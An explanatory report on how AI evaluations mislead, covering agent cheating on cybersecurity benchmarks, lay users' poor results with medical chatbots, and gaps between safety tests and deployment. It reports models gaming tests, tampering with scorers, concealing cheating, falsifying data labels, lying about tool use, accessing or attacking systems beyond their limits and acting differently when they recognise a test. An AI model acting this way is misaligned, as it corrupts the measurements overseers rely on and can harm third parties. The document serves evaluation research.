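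| | No instruction | Standard instruction | Strictest instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 (37.1%) | 30 (14.7%) | 11 (5.9%) |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Pass rate without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Attempts that involved cheating, successful or not | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

Without an instruction, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once, nearly always by searching the web. The instructions reduced web searching much more than attempts to find the flag in the test system. Seven models that hadn't looked there without an instruction did so under the strictest one. Models also responded very differently to the instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 went from cheating on 65% of tasks to none, while eight models still passed at least one task by cheating under the strictest instruction.

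Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap between 41.5% and 26.1% to cheating and conclude that some scores were inflated up to five times. Their own results suggest that the pass rate overstated ability by much less. To get 26.1%, they counted every cheated pass as a failure, although the agent might have solved the task without the shortcut. GPT-5.4, the model with the fivefold inflation, passed ten tasks without an instruction, only two of them cleanly, but it solved nine cleanly under the standard instruction.

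Among the 21 models with usable runs in both conditions, the pass rate was 42.4% without an instruction, and the clean rate was 36.0% under the standard instruction. The gap of about 6 points is probably a better estimate of how much the pass rate overstated what the models could do unaided. It could still be too small, because the audit may have missed some cheating and couldn't detect solutions that a model had learned in training.

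### Why earlier audits found less cheating

In late 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old test records for cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) reports successful cheating in 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench records. On SWE-bench Verified, the rates were 0.1% for looking up newer versions of the code and 0.2% for getting around the tests. Kouremetis and colleagues cite the Meerkat study, an April 2026 audit that found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench records (3.4%).

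Part of the difference arises because CAISI divided by all records. On that basis, Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes are 15.4% of the 506 attempts without an instruction, which is still about 50 times CAISI's rate. Dreadnode also counted failed attempts to cheat, which CAISI found were much more common than successful ones. But these affect only the 33.0% figure, so they can't explain why 37.1% of passes involved cheating.

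The definition of a cheated pass probably explains more. Dreadnode counted a pass as cheated if the agent had searched for the puzzle or competition by name, even if it never found a solution, so the agent may have solved some of the 78 honestly after a fruitless search. The Dreadnode agents also had dedicated search tools, and most of the models were newer. In CAISI's records, only o3 and GPT-5 had found Cybench solutions online.

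Instructions could account for much of the rest. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may already include rules that discourage cheating. Under their own strictest instruction, 5.9% of passes involved cheating, which isn't far from Meerkat's 3.4%.

Results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) fit this explanation. It sets a scope and rules for each of its cybersecurity tasks. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked tried to break them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, which range from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Three of the five models also appear in Dreadnode's study:

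| Model | AISI | Dreadnode, no instruction | Dreadnode, standard | Dreadnode, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |

For all three, AISI's rate is between Dreadnode's rates with no instruction and with the strictest instruction. The tasks differed, and each Dreadnode figure comes from only 23 attempts, so the match is rough.

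Cheating rates also depend on the type of task. Kouremetis and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that models cheated in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks but in over 30% on research engineering. Other agents can also affect the rate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. A model therefore has no single cheating rate, and a rate measured on a lone agent may be far too low for the same model in a team.

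AISI found that the models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning wasn't a dependable way to detect cheating either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions.

### The low rates of December 2026

In December 2026 the testing company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives cheating rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

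These results reflect differences between developers more than differences between generations of models. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen, whose report dates from mid-November, cheated in 18.6% of runs. AISI and Dreadnode found no clear relation between a model's ability and how often it cheated. AISI attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models, which is consistent with Gray Swan's results.

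They also can't be compared directly with Dreadnode's. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer and actions that cross a boundary or defeat the purpose of the task. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using. That is a serious failure for a user, but it differs from looking up a test answer.

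A low cheating rate may also partly reflect the model recognizing that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that invites cheating, telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. On the same group's unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two were level in Gray Swan's results. The low rates are encouraging, but they don't yet show that these models take as few shortcuts in ordinary work.

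### When a shortcut is a fair solution

AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Hamin and Edelman instead ask whether the agent exploited a gap between what the evaluation should measure and how it works. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, explains that what matters for this purpose is the evaluator's intent, not the model's.

The same action can meet one definition but not the other. In Dreadnode's condition without an instruction, the agents had search tools and no rule against using them, so searching for a published solution is weak evidence that a model is untrustworthy. It still spoiled the measurement if the evaluator wanted to know whether the model could find a vulnerability on its own.

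Whether looking up a known weakness should count as skill depends on how the model will be used. A security tester who does this is doing the job well, so a pass with web search may be the right measure for routine checks of old software, but there is nothing to look up for new software. CAISI found a similar ambiguity in a test where agents had to exploit a particular software flaw to take a server offline. Some agents instead flooded the server with data until it stopped responding. A real attacker might be satisfied with that, but a defender can't tell from the pass whether the model can exploit the flaw.

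Tampering with a test is easier to classify. Ehud Reiter's blog post *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* points out that software companies value tests because tests help them deliver better products. A developer gains nothing from a passed test if the program is still broken.

An evaluator who has decided that a shortcut doesn't count can correct the score in several ways. Under Dreadnode's rule, cheated passes become failures. The evaluator can also leave out every attempt that involved cheating, much as Anthropic did with cheated trials in its software engineering results for Claude Opus 4.7, or forbid the shortcut and run the test again. The table applies each method to Dreadnode's counts, using the standard instruction for the repeat.

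| Model | All passes count | Cheated passes fail | Cheated attempts left out | Clean passes in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83% | 35% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 65% | 83% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 9% | 20% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 39% | 45% | 52% |

Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 15 of the 23 tasks and solved the other eight. Leaving out the 15 gives it a perfect score, but only on the tasks where it didn't cheat, which may well have been the easier ones. Counting its cheated passes as failures puts it 30 points behind GPT-5.5, yet in the repeat it was 13 points ahead. That lead is only three tasks, and Kouremetis and colleagues warn that chance alone can produce a difference of four tasks between two runs of the same model. The 30-point deficit, however, mostly reflects how often Opus 4.8 took an available shortcut, and is weak evidence of which model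 is better at finding vulnerabilities.

Repeating the run with the shortcut forbidden is the best of these methods for measuring ability, preferably with the shortcut also blocked, since some models ignore the instruction. A buyer also needs the cheating rate from the original run. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed ten tasks, but GPT-5.4 cheated on eight of them and Gemini on only one. If users will give an agent the same tools and no rules, that difference may matter more to them than a few points on an ability score.

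## Medical questions answered alone and with patients

A test score earned without cheating can still mislead if nobody will use the model the way it was tested. Medical benchmarks usually give a model a complete, well-written case and grade its answer. A patient using the model has to decide which symptoms to mention, make sense of the reply and act on it. The patient and model together can do far worse than the model alone.

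### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested language models both alone and with members of the public. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions the symptoms might indicate.

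In autumn 2024, participants in the UK read up to two scenarios each, written as if the symptoms were their own. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. Everyone chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 answers.

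When the models received the scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the level of care about as well as these participants did. It was significantly better at naming relevant conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of success, which implies a rate of just under half.

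The 60-point gap in naming conditions may partly come from the scoring rule. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours answers that list more conditions, and participants named only 1.33 on average. The level of care is a fairer comparison because every answer had to be one of five options. On that measure, the gap was about 13 points, and for Llama 3 it wasn't statistically significant. But the scoring rule can't explain why chatbot users did worse than the control group, since both groups were scored the same way.

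The participants weren't ill, and each earned £2.25. Real patients have more reason to be careful, but they are also under stress and don't have their symptoms written out in front of them.

### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues also checked which conditions came up in the conversations, so it is possible to see roughly where the right answers disappeared.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
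|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions per final answer (95% interval) | 0.42 to 0.54 | 0.39 to 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.43 |

A different model comes first in each row, although the margins of error in the last two rows overlap.

Some of the loss happened because users left out information. The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. One user given the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

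The models also made mistakes. In two answers, a model focused on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. In two other conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user gave more details. A model gave one participant part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

In the most serious example, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, but only the second person had written that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. The first answer was dangerous either way, but GPT-4o might have avoided it by asking how the headache began.

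Users also did little better than choosing at random when picking from the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers.

A rough calculation shows how much each step mattered. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations but appeared in at most 34.5% of final answers. If users learned of it only from the model, they kept it at most half the time:

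0.69 × 0.50 ≈ 0.345

If users had described everything and the models had done as well as they did alone, but users had still kept only half of the right suggestions, the success rate would have been 0.95 × 0.50, or about 47%. The control group achieved roughly that without a chatbot. If users had given the same descriptions as they did but kept every right suggestion, the rate would have been 69%. This calculation is crude, because a model with fuller information might also give clearer and more convincing advice. But it suggests that more correct answers were lost after the model named the right condition than before.

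### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Trials with people are expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper metrics would have predicted their results. The first was accuracy on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. The models' exam scores were higher than their users' scores in 56 of 60 comparisons and largely uncorrelated with them. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The models could also name relevant conditions without being given options, so the multiple-choice format, which can inflate exam scores, isn't the main problem here.

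The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the difference in level. It concerns which scenarios people found hard, and some scenarios had very few matching exam questions (six for tinnitus and ten for bleeding around the brain). Scores based on so few questions are noisy, which can hide a real relationship. The study also tested only three models, too few to show whether exam scores would correctly rank a larger group by how well they work with patients.

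The second metric replaced the human participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient without medical knowledge and consulted each of the three models, in 300 conversations in total. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%. Their rate for naming conditions was much closer to the human result than the models' scores alone were, but still far above it.

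Simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would struggle with. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never, whereas real people's choices varied. Real participants did only about 20 to 33 points better where the simulated patients were always right than where they were always wrong. Simulated patients' success at naming conditions had no relationship to real participants' success. Having one model play every patient probably misses much of the variety in what people leave out and misunderstand.

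*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also compares simulated and real users. The researchers made videos of up to 30 seconds that teach people how to start, steer and end a conversation with a health chatbot. Among 2,113 people in China, the videos raised a five-point rating of how well participants understood their own health needs from 2.34 to 2.95. An earlier test with simulated patients had overestimated this gain at 1.25 points, about twice the real figure. Both groups in the trial used the chatbot, and the rating came from the conversations, so the trial doesn't show whether anyone made better medical decisions.

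### Trials with clinicians and in clinics

Clinicians might be expected to use more of a model's ability than patients do, because they know which findings matter and can judge a suggested diagnosis. Early trials gave mixed results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with a language model and 74% for those without one. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group.

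Medical students gained far more in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 participants. Students with a model got 77.5% of the diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with a model made the right diagnosis, and none of the others did. Students may know enough to give the model the findings and to recognize a rare diagnosis they wouldn't have thought of. Outside medicine, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with models beat a control group on seven of eight benchmarks, but that the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

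Scoring answers to written cases against a key doesn't measure whether patients in a clinic recover. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. The clinicians were 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor. About half of the officers had records software with a language model that checked their notes and warned of possible errors.

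Expert reviewers judged that the officers with the model wrote better notes. Their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times those of the other officers. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio for failure was 0.77, which favours the model, but the 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes no effect. An evaluation that graded only the notes would have reported a clear success. Better notes may still have helped patients, because failures were too rare for the trial to detect a modest benefit. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

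Here, too, people often did not act on good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the software had raised its most serious alert, and they judged about 92% of the advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered only 28.4% of these decisions justified.

Two other clinical studies had more favourable results. In both, a chatbot interviewed patients before an appointment and passed the results to the doctor. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomized 2,069 patients at two Chinese medical centres. With the chatbot, consultations took 3.14 minutes instead of 4.41, and patients found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Doctors rated the coordination of care at 3.69 out of 5 instead of 1.73,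 but for the comparison group they received only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary would have been an improvement. The main outcomes were consultation time and the opinions of patients and doctors, not whether diagnoses were correct or patients recovered.

The other study tested Google's medical chatbot AMIE at a Boston hospital. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the physicians who watched every chat never had to stop one on preset safety grounds. Doctors who read the transcript before the visit found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions matched the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved patients' care.

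None of these results shows that the gap has narrowed for people who consult a chatbot by themselves. To measure that, a trial needs to test the model alone and lay users with the model on the same cases, preferably with a control group. In the two studies of patient interviews, a doctor judged the chatbot's suggestions, which avoided part of the problem. Models have also improved a lot since the 2024 trial with the public. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but don't know whether users will benefit. A closer test is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's trial, registered as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. It compared an AI chatbot with ordinary internet search, had 6,360 participants and finished in July 2025.

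### Better questions and better interfaces

One response to the trial with the public is that the models were too passive. Doctors interview patients because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and a chatbot could do the same. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 health conversations with chatbots and found that users often gave incomplete context or asked leading questions, which suggests that interviewing them would be useful. But the conversations averaged only about 2.3 user messages, which leaves little room for an interview.

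*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests start after someone has already put the patient's problem into words. It proposes checking whether a model asks key questions before giving advice and whether it corrects unsafe plans. It also cites a test in which OpenAI's ChatGPT Health advised care within 24 to 48 hours, rather than a visit to an emergency department, for more than half of the emergencies. But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes such failures partly to how the questions are presented. Its experiments had no human participants, so they don't show how patients would fare with a different format.

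Asking good questions is a separate skill from answering them. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and language models interviewed the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases, with up to 20 turns per case. The physicians diagnosed 48% correctly, about 22 percentage points more than the models. One model stopped after five turns and got 25% right. The comparison is fair, but the simulated patient may be easier or harder to interview than a real one.

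Tests of better interfaces often have the same weakness. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot guided by 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. The chatbot followed the flowcharts with 99.1% accuracy, but only in simulated conversations.

In *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs in Patients*, Hwang and Lee (2026) had clinical experts compare four models on questions from patients, and the experts rated GPT-4o highest. Hwang and Lee then built two chatbots from GPT-4o with the same medical documents, one of which also used the patient's own clinical data. After four weeks, dialysis patients with the personalized chatbot had lower unmet information needs about medication and diet than those with the other chatbot (2.93 versus 3.86 on a five-point scale). The experts' ratings of GPT-4o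 could not have predicted this difference, because both chatbots used the same model. However, each group had only 14 patients, and the personalized chatbot was not significantly better than standard care.

The interface argument is therefore plausible, but the rough calculation from the public trial suggests that asking more questions would not be enough. The chatbot also has to make clear to people which suggestion to act on, or pass its advice to someone who can tell.

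### What the score of a model alone is good for

Testing a model alone can rule it out for unsupervised use with patients, but can't show that it is ready. GPT-4o was the best of the three models at choosing the level of care, and it still chose wrongly in 35% of cases when given the full scenario. That error rate was reason enough not to let it direct patients unsupervised. The 94.9% score for naming a relevant condition didn't reveal this problem, so a solo test is much more informative if it measures the decision that users have to make.

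The solo score also helps developers find the cause of a failure. A model that does badly alone needs better medical knowledge or reasoning. If it does well alone but badly with people, more medical training is unlikely to help much, and developers should work on how it asks questions and explains its advice. For software that sorts complete written referrals without talking to patients, a test on similar referrals closely matches its deployed use.

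A model's score when it answers alone can't show whether patients are better off using it, because that depends on what they would use otherwise. Finding out requires a comparison group that works without the model, as in METR's trial with software developers. Bean and colleagues' control group had easy access to the NHS website, and the same chatbot might be more useful to people who have no comparable source.

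## Safety tests and behaviour in deployment

Before releasing a model, developers also test whether it will misbehave, for example by giving dangerous instructions, deceiving users or taking actions nobody approved. The usual metric is the share of test prompts on which the model misbehaves. That share can be hundreds of times higher than the rate in deployment, or zero for a model that will misbehave many times after release.

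### Prompts chosen to cause failures

Test writers look for difficult prompts because ordinary ones seldom cause failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes test sets built around conversations that earlier models had handled badly. It warns that error rates on these sets don't represent average traffic.

The difference was large for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports the model's failures on such prompts and in real ChatGPT conversations after release.

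| Type of disallowed output | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 real responses |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

The test rate was about 60 times the real rate for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence, so no single conversion factor would correct it. Sexual content was the most common of these failures in real use, but the test put harassment and violence far ahead of it, so a developer who relied on the test to fix the most frequent problem first would have picked the wrong one.

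### Failures too rare to appear in a test

If a model fails in a share q of conversations, independently each time, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n test conversations is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 prompts will then find no failures about 99% of the time. In 10 million conversations with users, the same model will fail about 100 times.

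A test with no failures still gives information, but only an upper limit on the true failure rate. At 95% confidence, that limit is roughly 3/n for n independent trials. For 1,000 prompts it is 0.3%, which would allow 30,000 failures in 10 million conversations. To have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-100,000 failure at least once, the developer would need about 300,000 prompts. Harder prompts would reveal it sooner, but they wouldn't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

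Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of a simulated research task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

Finding rare failures requires a large sample and a reliable search. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. That is about one in 47,000, so a sample of 1,000 would probably have contained none. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, in which Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

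### How well models recognize tests

More prompts won't help if a model behaves differently because it recognizes the test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open models classify 500 chat transcripts as tests or real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model reached 0.714, and 24 of the 37 scored above chance.

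Much of this came from recognising exam-like formatting. When the team used prompts whose format didn't reveal their purpose, the best score fell to 0.622. One model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to chance.

A stronger model did far better, but on tests that were easier to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The tests included competition mathematics and SWE-bench, and the model's reasoning mostly cited plain clues, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called `solution.py`. The real conversations it misclassified came largely from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

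Evaluators often measure a model's awareness of being tested by looking for statements of it in the model's written reasoning, which may miss many cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) searched six open models for a pattern of internal activity that separates tests from ordinary conversations. It found one in every model, yet a judge saw no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. Prompts whose internal activity looked more test-like were hardly more likely to produce a statement about being tested. The pattern may partly reflect formatting, since the tests and the ordinary conversations came from different datasets.

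Even stated awareness of being tested is now common in some safety tests. At a high reasoning setting, Apollo found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Training can increase awareness quickly. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a run in which it rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the US level within months.

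### Whether recognition changes behavior

A model can recognize every test and still behave exactly as it would with users. Let a be the share of test prompts that it recognizes. The failure rate in the test is then

test rate = a × (failure rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (failure rate when unaware)

Suppose a model fails on 2% of the prompts it doesn't recognize as tests and on none of those it does. If it recognizes half of the test prompts, the measured failure rate is 1%, half the rate the same prompts would produce in real use. If it recognizes 99%, the measured rate is 0.02%, a hundred times too low. But if it fails on 2% of prompts whether or not it recognizes them as tests, the measured rate is correct. Evaluators therefore need to know both how often the model recognizes tests and how much doing so changes its failure rate.

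cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that this information is missing for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states and had a judge model score the results. In 43% of its audit transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice, up from 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

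The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested but keep the task the same. In peralice's experiment, for example, a line about a benchmark sharply reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 but barely affected Fable 5.1, so the effect seems to depend on the model. peralice also gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, and it cheated. This is only one task, but the result is consistent with the model being more careful around obvious traps.

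Researchers can also weaken a model's awareness that it is being tested by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity as it runs. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* tested this on a model deliberately trained to write code differently when tested. Steering made the model act as it would in deployment, so the method worked in a case where the researchers already knew what that behaviour was.

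Anthropic tried steering on Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model in spring 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results, suppressing awareness made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Awareness seems to have made some of this model's results too favorable without reversing the comparison with its predecessors. However, Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering could degrade a model's answers, so some of the change in behavior may be unrelated to awareness.

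Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with different descriptions of the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, but only 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. These results show that the description affects compliance, but they don't support the team's broader claim that test results give an upper limit on how safely a model behaves in use.

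The UK's AI Security Institute encountered the same ambiguity when testing Astra. In simulated cybersecurity tasks whose rules didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the test overstates the danger. But the institute noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their limits. A model that is reckless in tests may also be reckless in real use if it mistakes real use for a test.

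*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* argues that a model's awareness of being evaluated compromises an evaluation's conclusions unless evaluators counteract it. The experiments support this most strongly for low failure rates in tests a model easily recognizes. Apollo similarly said that the low rates it found for Astra weren't substantial evidence either way, because the model was aware of being evaluated and the testing period was short. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a leading model for this reason.

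### Replaying real conversations

One response is to make tests from real use. OpenAI described this approach in December 2025 under the name production evaluations, and Williams and colleagues later developed it into a method for forecasting misbehavior:

1. Take random points in recent conversations with the current model, after removing information that identifies users. Keep everything up to the user's message and discard what followed.
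2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Have a judge model count each known kind. Its share of the responses is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The method addresses two problems, because the prompts have roughly the mix that users send and look like ordinary use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. In its written reasoning, it mentioned a safety test in 0.007% of replays and 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 26.8% in a set of tests for scheming.

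The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data. The sample excluded business customers, developers who reach the models through their own software, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not apply to those users or conversations.

### Forecasts compared with observed rates

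Across three releases, Williams and colleagues checked whether nine kinds of disallowed output became more or less common. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 20 of 27 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 16. The difference was larger in the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with replay right 12 times and the challenging prompts seven. Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were for extremism, where they had produced no failures for any model and so couldn't show a change.

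Predicting the actual rates was harder. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses. "Calculator hacking" means that the model used a web browser as a calculator but acted as if it had searched for information.

| Behavior | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
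| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay forecast almost exactly matched the sharp rise in lying about tools. Calculator hacking was forecast to fall, but the observed rate was 21 times the forecast.

Across 60 combinations of behavior and release, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Because the rates ranged from about one to several hundred per 100,000, the correlation could be this high even if individual forecasts were wrong by a factor of two or three.

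A simpler forecast, that every rate would stay where it was under the previous model, did about as well as replay. It was closer for nine of the 20 behaviors, and replay was no better overall by the scoring rule that the team had fixed in advance. Replay did better for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviors selected because they changed, and a developer can't know beforehand which ones those will be. Replay's clearest advantage is that it can predict a change.

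The GPT-5.4 forecasts in the table were finalised after the model's release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the method after the model came out and replaced the forecasts on 20 April, before looking at the observed rates. The first set was no better overall than assuming no change.

Most of the largest errors came from imperfect replay rather than from changes in what users asked. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with the same model, the rates sometimes differed from those in real use. Without that mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the mismatch came mainly from a difference between its software and the live product, which it has since corrected.

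Rare failures will remain a problem even with better software. With about 700,000 real responses, the team could expect to find a new type of misbehavior only if it occurred at least once in roughly 35,000 responses. A one-in-100,000 failure would appear about seven times, fewer than the ten that the team assumed it needed for reliable detection. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for their true share. That requires knowing which conversations are risky, and a new model with new tools may fail in situations that no old conversation contains.

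Agreement between the forecast and observed failure rates also can't show that the judge model is right. The same judge counts failures before and after release, so if it misses a kind of deception both times, the rates will match but both will be too low.

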